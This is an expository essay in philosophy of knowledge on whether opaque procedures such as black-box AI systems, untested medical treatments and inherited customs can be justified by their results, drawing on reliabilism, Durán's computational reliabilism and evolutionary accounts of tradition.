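# Can procedures that give no reasons be justified by their results?

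## What it means for a procedure to work without reasons

An unreasoned procedure is a custom, rule, intuition or system that yields decisions without giving reasons its users can state and check. Many such procedures work well. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing how they act, and machine learning systems produce answers in ways their own engineers cannot follow. Whether good results alone justify relying on such a procedure is a question in epistemology, the theory of knowledge and justified belief, and also in ethics, because people make these procedures binding on others.

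Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of machine learning, described a cancer patient choosing between an AI surgeon that cures 90% of its patients but cannot explain how it works and a human surgeon who cures 80%. *All Boxes Are Black* quotes the question he then asked: "Do you want the AI surgeon to be illegal?"

An older example is the preparation of bitter manioc, a starchy root that releases cyanide when eaten raw. Tukanoan cooks in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash it, then leave part of it standing for two days before they bake it. A cook who inherited this recipe cannot easily tell which steps matter. Joseph Henrich, who studies the evolution of culture, calls such steps causally opaque in a chapter excerpted in the University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?* The patient has a track record that counts results over a stated set of cases, but the cook knows only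 that the people around her eat the root and seem well.

### Who lacks the reasons

"It works, but without reasons" can describe four quite different situations.

Sometimes the reasons behind a procedure are known, but not to the person using it. COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again, is a black box because its owner keeps the details private. Doboszewski and Elder (2026) note in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* that its documentation suggests a calculation simple enough for a person to follow. If the owner disclosed the details, users could learn the reasons. The manioc cook could now learn the reasons for her method too, since researchers have measured how much of the poison remains after each step. Her distant ancestors couldn't, because nobody in their day knew them.

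Doctors also use some treatments when nobody knows why they work. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) argues that if doctors can be justified in prescribing a drug they cannot explain, they could be justified in relying on a generally reliable AI, at least as far as medical outcomes go. Peter Wang, the head of the software company Anaconda, similarly replied to Hinton that anyone who takes a pill is already trading a chance of cure against a chance of complications. The analogy seems right about the missing mechanism, but it leaves out the quality of the evidence. A new drug normally reaches patients after trials, whereas Hinton stipulates his 90%.

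People may also have false reasons for a procedure that works. Naskapi hunters in Labrador used to heat a caribou's shoulder blade over coals and read the cracks as a map of where to hunt, believing that the bone could point the way to game. Henrich conjectures that the ritual helped because the cracks were close to random. Hunters tend to return to places where they have had luck, but caribou learn to avoid places where they have met people, so following the cracks would have helped by breaking the hunters' habit.

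Finally, the reasons may be good but too long for anyone to follow. In 1977 the mathematicians Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the Four Color Theorem, which says that any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that no two neighbouring regions match. Their argument reduced the problem to 1,834 networks of points and lines, which a supercomputer took over a month to check. No person can go through that proof line by line, but Duede and Davey (2024) point out in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* that Appel and Haken knew exactly what the computer was doing at every moment, because it was doing what they would have done by hand, only faster. Every step is a reason in the ordinary mathematical sense.

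Many procedures that give no reasons are what philosophers call epistemically opaque. Paul Humphreys, who wrote about computer simulation, called a process opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know everything about the process that bears on whether to accept its result. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) stresses that opacity, on this definition, is relative to a particular person. COMPAS is opaque to the defendant but may be quite clear to the company that sells it. Humphreys called a process essentially opaque if the person could not possibly find out what they would need to know. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, emphasizes timing and responsibility, in that the person who has to decide cannot survey the steps soon enough for it to help.

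Human minds, like computers, are often opaque in this sense to each other and to themselves, as Schliesser (2026) observes in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*. The human surgeon with the 80% cure rate can talk about an operation, but that account may leave out some of what guided it.

Causal opacity and epistemic opacity overlap but are not the same. The cook can see and name every step of her recipe, but she doesn't know what the steps do to the root. A defendant facing a secret score can't see the steps that produced it. An engineer with a trained neural network is closer to the cook than to the defendant, because the engineer can inspect every number in the network.

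### Believing, following, imposing

Hinton's puzzle moves in two sentences from a patient's choice to a legal ban, which raise different questions. Results might justify believing a procedure's output, following the procedure oneself, or imposing it on other people, and one can accept any of these without the others.

Suppose that before operating, the AI surgeon prints a statement that the tumour has spread to the lymph nodes. A patient who mainly wants to live, and who knows only the two cure rates, has a strong reason to choose the machine, because it cures ten more people in every hundred, but has little reason to believe the printout. The 90% is the share of patients cured, and nobody has counted how many of the printed statements were true. A machine that removed the nodes from every patient as a precaution could have an excellent cure rate and still be wrong much of the time about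 whether the cancer had spread to them.

Suppose that a health ministry makes the machine compulsory. Some patients would give up ten points of survival to have a surgeon who can tell them what they stand to lose and why. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* allows for this preference, since it treats medicine as involving relations between persons as well as cures, and says that an opaque system deprives patients of answers to key questions about their treatment. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Surgery* (2020) cites a narrower position, that a right to be informed protects the patient well enough without a right to an explanation. But even on the narrower view, the cure rate isn't enough to justify compulsion, because a patient can be fully informed and still have no say. The figures that make the machine a sensible choice could be strong enough to show that a ban would be a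 mistake, which is what Hinton was asking about, but too weak to justify making the machine compulsory.

Duede and Davey discuss the philosopher Tyler Burge's case of a mathematical genius whose explanations nobody else can understand. If the genius has been right often enough, other people have inductive grounds for believing the next theorem, just as they have for expecting the sun to rise. Duede and Davey deny that this amounts to mathematical knowledge. *Deep Learning and Knowledge* (2024) makes a related distinction using Gilbert Ryle's idea of knowing how. It argues that deep neural networks produce knowledge-how but generally not knowledge with a rationale. A reliabilist, who holds that a belief is justified if the process behind it usually yields true beliefs, would be less troubled by the missing rationale.

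### How training produces a system nobody can read

The most discussed opaque systems are neural networks, even though the way people build them is well understood. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, describe the standard case, supervised learning. Researchers collect examples that pair an input with the right answer, such as a picture of an animal with the animal's name. They set up a network of many small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each incoming number by an adjustable factor called a weight, adds up the results, applies a simple fixed function to the sum, and sends the output to other neurons.

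At the start the weights are more or less arbitrary and the answers are useless. A loss function measures how wrong the answers are. A common choice is the squared error, $(y - f_w(x))^2$, where $x$ is the input, $y$ is the right answer and $f_w(x)$ is the network's answer when its weights are $w$. An algorithm called gradient descent then calculates, for each weight, whether raising or lowering it would reduce the average loss on the examples. It moves every weight a little in that direction and repeats.

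With one weight, this is easy to do by hand. Let the network's answer to an input $x$ be $wx$, let the only example pair the input 2 with the answer 6, and start from $w = 1$. The network's answer is 2, so the loss is $(6-2)^2 = 16$. The slope of the loss is $-16$, and a step of one tenth of the slope raises $w$ to 2.6. The answer is now 5.2 and the loss is 0.64. The next step gives $w = 2.92$, and further steps bring $w$ closer to 3. Anybody can see the reason for the finished network's answers, because it multiplies each input by three.

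Reading the weights fails for large language models, which have billions of them. A single answer depends on enormous numbers of weights at once, and no researcher gave any of them a meaning. The loss depends only on the answers, so two sets of weights that give the same answers score the same, even if a person could make sense of only one. The arrangement of the weights is also partly arbitrary. One can reorder the ten neurons of a small layer, along with their connections, in 3,628,800 ways without changing any output. This is why *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) can describe neural networks as fully transparent in a mathematical sense and still say it is unclear how their weights carry out whatever they have learned.

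Duede and Davey illustrate the difference with an imaginary rival to Appel and Haken. A mathematician trains a network on graphs known to be four-colourable and graphs known not to be. The network then classifies new graphs without error. Within a minute or so, it reports that all 1,834 graphs the theorem needs are four-colourable. The supercomputer gave the same answer, but nobody can say how the network evaluated any of the graphs.

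I don't think the literature settles whether such a network has reasons that are too complex to follow, like the Four Color proof, or is more like the drug that nobody understands. If the weights carry out a method that a person could in principle state, research might recover it. But there may be no description of what the network does that is much shorter than the list of weights, and then it isn't obvious that there is anything to recover. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* goes further and suggests that a black box's deliberations arguably can't count as reasons at all, since nobody can follow or evaluate them. That would make the Four Color computation an awkward case, because nobody can follow the whole of that either.

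One might also fail to understand two things about a trained network. Stein and Raidl use "prediction opacity" for ignorance of which patterns in the world the network's weights encode, and "learning opacity" for ignorance of how the weights reached their values. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) makes a similar division between inference opacity and training opacity. It links inference opacity to models with more parameters than a person can hold in short-term memory, a standard by which even quite small models are opaque.

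Duede and Davey say that the way people train these models is not opaque, and that students in a first course often write the training code themselves. Stein and Raidl say that learning is opaque even to designers with full access to it. I think both are right, because the rule for changing the weights is short and clear, but the path the weights take under it is very hard to predict or explain. Stein and Raidl compare training to natural systems in which tiny differences grow, like a ball balanced on the ridge of a roof. Slightly different starting weights, or different training data, can lead to different final weights. They argue that this sensitivity is inherent in how networks learn, so some of the opacity may be irreducible.

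Even if they are right about learning, people might still be able to find out what a network has learned. Someone can know how a procedure arose without understanding how it works, or the reverse. Nobody can take in the whole of a decision tree (a set of nested if-then rules) with a million rules, but one can still trace how each rule came from the data. With manioc, a chemist can measure what each step of the recipe removes without knowing how the Tukanoans came to adopt it.

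### What "good results" leaves open

Researchers normally accept a trained network because it does well on a test set, a batch of examples held back from training. Since the system gets used because of its good results, it matters how researchers decide which results are good.

An overall cure rate may not show which patients benefit. Suppose that one patient in ten has a rare kind of tumour, and that the AI surgeon cures half of those patients and a little over 94% of everyone else. Its overall rate is still 90%. If the human surgeon cures 80% of both groups, a patient with the rare tumour should choose the human, but they couldn't learn this from the AI's overall rate.

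The choice of measure can matter as much. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Surgery* describes a system, trained on records of over 50,000 operations, that helped staff anticipate 30% of episodes of dangerously low blood oxygen, up from 15%. That figure doesn't show how many patients avoided harm. Hatherley (2025), in *Data over dialogue*, argues that a less accurate system that doctors can interpret may do more for patients' health than a more accurate black box. This could easily happen if seeing why a system raised an alarm lets doctors tell which alarms to ignore. Customs raise the same difficulty. The University of Notre Dame page argues, against Henrich, that cultural evolution may favour practices that help people survive and reproduce without favouring those that are more truthful, more moral or more pleasant.

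Results also depend on when they are measured. Manioc that has only been boiled tastes fine and causes no immediate illness, but the damage from the remaining cyanide can take years to appear. A cure rate measured six months after surgery could mislead in the same way.

A result is good only in comparison with an alternative. Hinton compares an AI surgeon that has a 90% cure rate with a human surgeon who has an 80% cure rate, and much of the puzzle's force comes from how simple that comparison is. Vicki Boykis, who works with data, replied with a choice between two AI surgeons, each with an 80% cure rate, one running on outdated machine learning software and the other on spreadsheet look-ups. *All Boxes Are Black* takes her point to be that real choices will probably be between two badly built systems. A hospital might also compare the AI surgeon with a human surgeon who uses the machine's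 advice, or with not operating, and a 90% cure rate could look impressive against one of these and poor against the other.

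## Whether reliability alone can justify belief

Suppose comparisons show that a procedure whose workings nobody understands gives true answers far more often than any rival. Philosophers disagree about whether its reliability alone justifies believing its next answer. The dispute is only about belief, since a procedure can be reliable without anyone having the right to force it on others.

### Justification without access to reasons

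Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, dropped the common assumption that anyone who has a justified belief can say what justifies it. He noticed that wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalization, which produce beliefs we call unjustified, often lead to error, while perception, memory and good reasoning, which produce beliefs we call justified, usually lead to truth. He proposed that this difference in reliability makes a belief justified or unjustified.

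Goldman's theory is called process reliabilism. A belief that doesn't rest on other beliefs, such as the belief that there is a mountain goat on the hillside, is justified if a reliable mental process caused it. A belief that someone infers or remembers is justified if the earlier beliefs it came from were justified and the process is conditionally reliable, meaning it usually gives true results from true beliefs. Goldman needed this condition because even faultless logic can lead from false premises to false conclusions. He held that justification comes in degrees, so someone who sees the goat from 30 yards is more justified than someone who glimpses it far away. He set no exact threshold for reliability and didn't require it to be perfect, so a justified belief can be false.

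On this account, a person who once had excellent evidence for a fact and has forgotten it can still be justified in believing the fact, even if they can't say why they believe it. In *Evidentialism*, Feldman and Conee (1985) defended the rival view that the quality of the believer's evidence determines whether a belief is justified. Many philosophers, called internalists, have also assumed that believers can tell at the time whether their beliefs are justified. An internalist has to either find something in the forgetful person's present state of mind that supports the belief or accept that it is no longer justified.

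Goldman decided, with some hesitation, to count only processes inside the believer's nervous system. This excludes a hospital server's computation of a diagnosis but includes the doctor's habit of accepting such diagnoses, which leads to true beliefs only if the diagnoses are usually true. Grindrod (2019) argues in *Computational Beliefs* that people can get justified beliefs from machine learning systems. For example, a driver can be justified in believing Google Maps about a traffic jam. But Grindrod doubts that a dating site's output justifies anyone in believing that two people are well matched.

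### The clairvoyant who has no evidence of his gift

Laurence BonJour published the best-known counterexample in 1980, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) sets it out along with the main replies. A man named Norman has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance. He has no evidence for or against the existence of such powers or his having one. One day he finds himself believing, without any accompanying image or feeling, that the President is in New York City. BonJour thought it obvious that Norman isn't justified. But a reliable process caused the belief, so process reliabilism seems to imply that he is.

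To explain why people judge Norman harshly, Goldman later suggested that we keep mental lists of approved and disapproved processes, based on the results we have seen from them, and judge an unfamiliar process by its resemblance to those on the lists. Clairvoyance resembles extrasensory perception, which many people disapprove of, so they judge against Norman even after hearing that his gift never fails. This may well be how people judge such cases, but it doesn't help much with new machines, because the verdict on an unfamiliar system would depend on what it happened to remind people of.

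Jack Lyons changed the theory instead. He holds that a belief not based on inference is justified only if it comes from a "primal system", one that develops through both learning and innate constraints and whose reasoning its owner cannot introspect. Eyesight qualifies, but Norman's power doesn't if it came from something like a neurosurgeon's prank, which Lyons thinks the story invites readers to assume. This account doesn't treat opacity as a defect, because a system must be opaque to its owner to justify beliefs directly.

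One can also grant that Norman's belief starts out justified but argue that something defeats it. Goldman's original proposal was roughly that a belief loses its justification if the believer could have used another reliable process that would have made them give it up. Suppose Alice sees a red vase, and a friend tells her that it is a white vase under red light. If Alice had believed her friend, she would have stopped believing that the vase was red. Norman could have asked what grounds he had for his belief about the President, and found none. This seems the most natural reply, but it concedes a lot. If noticing a lack of reasons is enough to defeat a belief, reliability justifies the beliefs only of people who have reasons or who never wonder whether they have any.

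Hinton's patient knows the AI surgeon's cure rate, which is evidence about the surgeon, whereas Norman has no evidence of his own reliability. Norman's case is an objection to justifying a belief by reliability that the believer has no evidence of. It is a much weaker objection to relying on a known track record, because a track record is an ordinary inductive reason, which an internalist can accept. The manioc cook is between the two, with some experience of results but no count of cases.

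But the evidence has to come from outside the source. Vogel, another critic of reliabilism, described a driver, Roxanne, who believes whatever her fuel gauge shows. She reads "Full", concludes that the tank is full, and notes that the gauge was right this time. After many such readings, she infers that the gauge is reliable. If the gauge works, a reliable process produced each of her beliefs, yet she has never tested the gauge. A hospital would make the same mistake if it scored a diagnostic system against records that doctors had filled in by copying the system's diagnoses. One proposed remedy is to disallow any investigation that could never have counted against the source.

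### One output with several success rates

Only kinds of process have success rates, and every single act of forming a belief belongs to many kinds. Goldman saw this difficulty himself, and Conee and Feldman argued in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* that a complete reliabilist theory must clearly specify which processes it refers to.

Suppose a system reads chest X-rays and reports whether the patient has pneumonia. It is right on 920 of 1,000 test images (92%), but on only 70 of the 100 taken with portable machines that staff wheel to the bedside (70%). It reported pneumonia on 40 of the portable images and was right on 34 of them (85%). Now it reports pneumonia from a new patient's portable X-ray, and the doctor believes it. With a reliability threshold of 80%, the doctor is justified if the process is "reading a chest X-ray", unjustified if it is "reading a portable X-ray", and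 justified again if it is "reporting pneumonia from a portable X-ray". One could narrow the description until it fitted only this patient's image, and the success rate would then be either 100% or 0%.

Goldman thought that we ordinarily describe processes broadly. He also suggested counting only processes that can take in beliefs about any subject. His example was a person who believes whatever the Pope asserts. He wrote that we wouldn't regard this person's beliefs as justified even if the Pope were infallible. But a doctor who believes whatever the X-ray system reports does something very similar, so the restriction would also stop reliabilists from calling the doctor's belief justified on that basis.

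Later reliabilists have looked to psychology, statistics or ordinary speech for the right description of a process, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. Beebe proposed dividing a process into narrower kinds until no further division makes a statistical difference. This sensibly separates portable X-rays from the rest and ignores irrelevant details such as what the doctor is wearing. Dutant and Olsson object that the method either fails to pick out one kind or makes reliability collapse into truth. The collapse could happen, for example, with a fixed program that always gives the same answer for the same image. If one divides the images finely enough, the program is always right on some classes and always wrong on others.

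Olsson's own suggestion relies on how people name things. When Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues asked people to name objects, over 98% of the answers in one study used the same middle-level word, as "dog" is between "animal" and "labrador". If people describe ways of forming beliefs similarly, they would probably say that the doctor's belief came from "the AI reading the X-ray", which picks out the 92% figure. But a doctor who knew about the portable machines would be foolish to use that figure.

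Goldman has more recently denied that anyone needs a unique description. Henry watches his friend Geraldine sink more than 80% of her basketball shots, and he can call her technique reliable even if he can't describe it in detail. This seems right when only one rate is available. The doctor has three, and probably does best with the narrowest description that covers enough cases to give a dependable rate.

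Success rates also change over time. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, imagines a doctor who enters the same details for two similar patients, one before a software update and one after, and gets two different diagnoses. The new version could be worse on cases like these even if it is better overall. It isn't obvious whether the new version's record should include the old version's successes.

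### Durán's indicators of reliability

Juan Durán's computational reliabilism applies Goldman's idea to algorithms. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) compares two definitions of a justified belief in an algorithm's output. Under the definition he attributes to advocates of transparency, a person is justified if and only if someone has shown, directly or indirectly, how the algorithm reached the output, and the person has reasons to believe that it did so in that way. Under Durán's own definition, a person is justified if and only if a reliable algorithm produced the output. A reliable algorithm produces true outputs most of the time, and its makers must have specified, coded and maintained it using what he calls reliability indicators. By "true" he means adequate for the purpose at hand.

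"Most of the time" could refer to how often the outputs are in fact true, or to a propensity, which also covers what would happen in cases that never arise. Goldman's 1979 paper left this open. Durán called the view frequentist in an earlier manuscript, *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism*, but prefers propensity in the 2025 chapter. A fair coin that has landed heads eight times out of ten has a record of 80% heads and a propensity of 50%. An algorithm that has done well so far may have been lucky or had easy cases, and one that nobody has used yet may be reliable. The choice between the two readings seems to matter quite a lot, because if reliability is a propensity, then a track record is only evidence of it, and other evidence can count too. Durán, however, says that nothing in his chapter depends on the choice.

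His indicators are meant to supply that evidence, and he sorts them into three types. One type, technical performance, covers how developers collect data, choose a design, test the program and handle errors. One test compares the algorithm's predicted course of a disease with the records of earlier patients of the same type. Durán's example of failure is Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients overdoses. Its makers had tested the software too little, its error messages were cryptic, and it had no backup to keep a software fault from harming patients. An outsider could have learned all of this without understanding how the program computed any particular dose.

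Scientific practice concerns whether the algorithm draws on accepted theories and expert knowledge. BenevolentAI, a system that searches biomedical data for drugs, identified the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for COVID-19. It represented known relations between diseases, genes and drugs, and its users could see that baricitinib acts on a protein involved in the virus's entry into cells. Durán imagines a twin system that makes the same suggestion from data analysis alone. He says researchers wouldn't be justified in believing the twin's suggestion until they had related it to what they knew about the disease and run some clinical trials.

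Social scrutiny includes debate, replication and acceptance by the relevant communities. After a team announced its proposal to use baricitinib, Favalli and colleagues warned that the drug could weaken the body's defences against other viruses, which would be especially dangerous for immunodeficient patients. The team largely agreed, and research on the drug continued with a clearer idea of who should not take it.

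Durán says that no indicator guarantees reliability and that each indicator's weight depends on the context. He doesn't say what to do when indicators conflict, so two reviewers could agree on every fact about an algorithm and still disagree about whether it is reliable. He also allows that an algorithm may be reliable in only one place. He cites IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs came close to the local clinicians' best diagnosis. The mismatch alone doesn't show whether Watson or the clinicians were wrong.

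### A classifier that labels faces as criminal

Durán's main test case is a neural network that the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016. They used over 1,850 identity photographs, about 1,120 of people without criminal convictions and about 730 of people who were wanted by the police or had been convicted. The network classified each photograph as "criminal" or "non-criminal" from facial features such as the distance between the eyes and the curve of the mouth. Wu and Zhang reported an AUC of 0.954 and announced a "law of normality for faces of non-criminals".

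AUC stands for "area under the curve". Durán takes the figure to mean that the network classified faces correctly about 95% of the time, but AUC measures how well a classifier ranks cases. The network gives each face a score $s$, and

$$\text{AUC} = P(s_{\text{criminal}} > s_{\text{non-criminal}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_{\text{criminal}} = s_{\text{non-criminal}}),$$

where one picks one face at random from each group. An AUC of 0.954 means that the face from the criminal group gets the higher score in about 95% of such pairs. The share of correct labels depends on where users put the cut-off. Suppose that a network gave every face in the criminal group a score between 0.3 and 0.4 and every other face a lower score. Its AUC would be a perfect 1. With a cut-off at 0.5, though, it would label everyone non-criminal and be right about 1,120 of the 1,850 people, or 61%.

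Even if the network's true accuracy were 95%, the belief that a flagged stranger is a criminal could be correct far less often. Suppose one person in a hundred is a criminal, and the network catches 95% of criminals and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. Among 10,000 people, it would flag 95 criminals and 495 others, so most beliefs that a flagged person is a criminal would be false. A reliabilist can object to those beliefs without knowing anything more about the network.

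Wu and Zhang checked whether the network could have produced its result from noise. They retrained it on photographs with randomly assigned labels, and its accuracy fell to 48%, about the level of chance. This suggests that the original groups of photographs differed in some way, but it doesn't show that the difference had to do with crime. If the people without convictions had smiled slightly more for their photographs, for example, the network could have learned to recognise smiles. Durán reports that Wu and Zhang tried to control for lighting, angle and clothing, but he wonders whether the result would hold for a larger and more varied collection.

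Durán goes further and denies that the network's output would justify believing someone is a criminal, however accurate the network was. He points out that Ptolemy's model of the heavens predicted well but was wrong about how the planets move, and that developers can manufacture accuracy by choosing data and settings. He also argues that criminality is a social category that depends on laws and institutions, and that the network had no connection with criminology or psychology. Finally, he argues that Wu and Zhang's appeal to AUC is circular because it uses the network's own functions to justify what those functions produced. This last argument seems mistaken. AUC compares the network's scores with labels from police and court records, so it is evidence from outside the network, though only about who was wanted or convicted, not who committed a crime.

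Durán's other arguments could support two different conclusions. The first is that Wu and Zhang have given us too little evidence that the network would label new faces correctly. A reliabilist can accept this. The second is that even a network that did label new faces correctly, across all the relevant cases, would not justify belief, because it isn't tied to a theory of crime. Durán's phrase "however accurate" implies this second conclusion, which makes justification require more than reliability. The comparison with Ptolemy seems to support only a weaker point, that good predictions don't show that a theory is true. Someone who used Ptolemy's tables to predict where Mars would appear could still be justified in believing the prediction.

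So Durán's indicators partly bring reasons back in. They are mostly reasons for thinking the algorithm is good, and don't explain why it gave a particular output. The user also doesn't have to be the one who holds them. Under Durán's definition, a nurse who knows nothing about a system's development would be justified as long as others had developed it well. But Durán also writes that we have justification "by identifying" the indicators, which suggests that somebody has to know about them. Norman would pass a test of reliability alone, but would fail if someone had to identify where his gift came from. BenevolentAI is only partly a case of results without reasons, because its users can check a biological explanation for the drug it picked.

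Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, doubts that reliability is enough for science as a collective enterprise. Scientists constantly depend on colleagues whose work they cannot check. According to a widely held view, this is acceptable only because those colleagues can answer for what they do. Scientists can likewise depend on an instrument they don't understand if some responsible person does understand it, but nobody understands an essentially opaque system in this way. This is a particular problem for Durán's social scrutiny, because people can debate and replicate a system's results even if none of them can answer for how the system reached those results.

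### When the expert and the machine disagree

When a specialist and an opaque system recommend different treatments, the specialist can't ask the system for its reasons, as they could ask a colleague. Hatherley uses the term "reconciliation problem" for the question of how far the specialist should revise their own judgement, and reports an answer from Durán and Jongsma, which is to defer to the specialist or the system, whichever is more reliable.

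For questions with two possible answers, arithmetic supports this rule. Suppose that the system is right in 90 cases out of 100, the doctor is right in 80, and their mistakes are independent. Only the system is right in 18 cases, and only the doctor is right in 8. The system is therefore right in 18 of their 26 disagreements, or 69%, which is much less than 90% but still more than half. If their mistakes overlap differently, the figure can be anywhere from 67% to 100%. The more reliable party is always right in more of the disagreements.

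Hatherley objects that people rarely know whether the machine or the expert is more reliable. Studies that claim machines beat experts have often turned out to be exaggerated or misleading. Which one is more reliable can also differ between the whole population, the local community and patients with a particular disease, and there may be no obvious reason to prefer the comparison for one of these groups. This is the generality problem again, in a situation where someone has to choose a treatment.

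A reliabilist could reply that the theory was never meant to give advice. Goldman wanted to state the conditions under which a belief is justified, and he left open whether the believer could tell that those conditions held. This is a fair defence of Goldman but a weaker one of Durán, who asks when researchers are justified in believing an algorithm's output and hopes that his indicators will help them find out. His point that reliability can be local is more useful, because it leads us to look at cases like this one. A hospital could count past disagreements between its own doctors and the system and record who turned out to be right. Until then, the doctor might order another test, and may have to treat the patient without being justified in believing either answer.

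### Outputs that anyone can check

The source of an output matters much less when people can check the output independently. If someone claims only that 8,051 is the product of two smaller whole numbers, one might want to know how often they are right about such things. Once they say that it is 83 times 97, one can multiply the numbers, and the check works even if they guessed or have often been wrong before. Duede and Davey's imaginary network reported only that each graph was four-colourable. If it had also printed the colourings, people could have checked its answers in the same way.

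Some scientific uses of opaque systems come close to this. Doboszewski and Elder argue that astronomers should trust machine learning in black hole imaging only where other methods provide independent checks. In one method they describe, α-DPI, a neural network proposes features of a black hole, such as the diameter of its bright ring, and a separate calculation tests how well each proposal fits the telescope data. This check is useful but weaker than checking by multiplication, because very different images can fit such sparse data.

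A formal proof allows a much stronger check. Lean is a program that tests whether every step of a proof written in a formal language follows from fixed rules. A model that produced nonsense 99 times in 100 would still be a good source of theorems if Lean rejected the nonsense. The reader then depends on Lean, whose rules people can inspect, and on someone having carefully checked that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem.

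Suppose a company publishes several hundred mathematical manuscripts produced by an opaque model, and only some of them come with Lean proofs. For those that do, the model's opacity and lack of a track record hardly matter. No program has checked the steps in the rest, so they could contain errors. Mathematicians can still check those arguments line by line, though more slowly. Until they do, anyone who believes the arguments is relying on the model's reliability. The formalized proofs are an uncertain guide to that reliability, because they may be the ones that were easiest to get right.

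## Whether the survival of a practice shows that it is beneficial

Nobody has counted the successes and failures of most old customs, so people who defend them cannot point to a track record. They often point to age instead, on the grounds that people would have dropped a custom by now if it did much harm. The reasoning has four steps:

1. People do the same thing in different ways, and some ways have better effects than others.
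2. People keep or copy the ways with better effects more often than the rest.
3. Over many generations, the ways with better effects therefore make up a growing share of those that survive.
4. So a practice that has lasted a long time probably has good effects, even if nobody knows what they are.

An evolutionary functionalist thinks a practice exists, or deserves trust, because its effects led people to keep and copy it. Edmund Burke, Friedrich Hayek and Joseph Henrich each defended a version of this view, but they disagree about how this selection happens and how much we can infer from it.

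### Burke, Hayek and Henrich

Burke, an Irish-born member of the British parliament, wrote *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790) against people who wanted to rebuild a state from first principles. He thought each person's own stock of reason was small, and people would do better to draw on the "general bank and capital of nations, and of ages". He expected to find "latent wisdom" in prejudice, by which he meant opinions that people inherit rather than work out for themselves. As far as Burke had a mechanism in mind, it was that generations of people living under an institution noticed what went wrong and repaired it. He urged great caution in pulling down an institution that had served the common purposes of society tolerably well for ages. This test considers how well the institution has worked as well as its age, so it assumes that somebody can judge its results.

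In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960) and *The Fatal Conceit* (1988), the economist Friedrich Hayek explained the survival of practices mainly by competition between groups. In his account, some groups happened to adopt rules such as respect for private property. These groups became richer and more numerous, partly by attracting outsiders, and their rules spread with them, without anyone having to understand why the rules worked. But Hayek denied that this made surviving traditions good, and remarked that cockroaches have survived for a long time too. He claimed that a modern economy couldn't feed its population without these particular rules.

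In Henrich's version, much of the selection happens when people learn from each other. Henrich (2023), in *How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human*, describes how each generation picks up practices from the one before, filters and recombines them, and passes on a larger and more useful stock. Learners copy people who show signs of success, skill and prestige, and they also tend to do what most people around them do. A population can end up with effective methods even though nobody has weighed their advantages and drawbacks. Henrich mainly wants to explain why humans have done so well as a species. He doesn't conclude that people should keep every custom they have, and he says even good learning abilities can produce "all manner of maladaptive practices".

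These differences affect what would count against each version. Burke's would be weakened if the people who suffered under an institution had never had the power to repair it. Hayek's would be weakened if a group had grown because its land was fertile and would have grown under other rules. Henrich's would fail for a particular custom if people had copied their neighbours with no regard, even indirect, for how well the neighbours' methods worked.

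### Customs that come in bundles

People can select a practice only if it has rivals. A region may have dozens of recipes for the same root, but a country has only one constitution at a time, and when the country changes it, it usually changes many other things as well.

Customs also spread together. In *The swashbuckling anthropologist*, a review of Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success*, Clarke and Heyes (2017) separate four kinds of selection that they think he fails to distinguish. In one, people copy better-designed products, such as more effective hammers. In another, whole packages of culture gain or lose followers. The other two concern genes and occur when culture changes which genes help an individual or when one group of related people replaces another. When people adopt a whole package, a useless or mildly harmful custom can spread because it comes with a good irrigation system.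 Henrich often describes explorers who starved in places where local people prospered. Such stories are good evidence that the local people's practices were adequate as a whole, but they don't show which ones mattered.

The biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin warned against this kind of mistake in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979). A spandrel, in their sense, is the tapering triangular space left over when a builder sets a dome on rounded arches. Anyone who puts a dome on four arches gets spandrels, whether or not they have a use for them, but mosaics fill the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice so well that a visitor might think the architect wanted the spaces for the mosaics. Gould and Lewontin complained that biologists divided an animal into separate traits and made up a story about what each one was for. If one story failed, the biologists made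 up another, and seldom considered that the trait might be a by-product or an accident. *Tyrannosaurus*, for example, may have found some use for its tiny front legs, but they could still have shrunk as a side effect of the growth of its head and hind legs.

The blog Scholar's Stage applies the same worry to Henrich. It says that much of any culture could be the equivalent of genetic drift, in which a variant becomes common by luck, and that "we have no way to tell" these customs from the useful ones. That seems too pessimistic, because researchers can sometimes leave out a step of a custom and measure what happens, or compare places that have the custom with similar places that don't. But both methods supply new evidence, and someone who knows only how old a custom is can't tell whether it serves a purpose or is a by-product.

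### Why people would copy the better practice

Suppose that quarrels between workers of different religions help employers keep wages low. In *Marxism, functionalism, and game theory* (1982), the social theorist Jon Elster argued that this benefit explains why the quarrels continue only if it helps cause them to continue. Employers might, for instance, make higher profits in towns where workers quarrel, and so open more factories there. Elster accepted explanations by benefit in biology because of natural selection, in which animals with a helpful trait leave more offspring, who inherit it. He thought that no equally general process works on societies.

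AcaWiki's *Functional Explanation*, a summary of a chapter by Elster, gives two principles that he opposed and named after earlier social scientists. Malinowski's principle is that all social phenomena have beneficial consequences that explain them. Merton's weaker principle is that if a social phenomenon has benefits that nobody intended or recognised, those benefits explain it. Both principles use benefits to explain a practice, whereas the survival argument treats a practice's persistence as evidence that it is beneficial. But the survival argument needs feedback from a practice's effects to its survival just as much, because without it a harmful custom would last as long as a helpful one.

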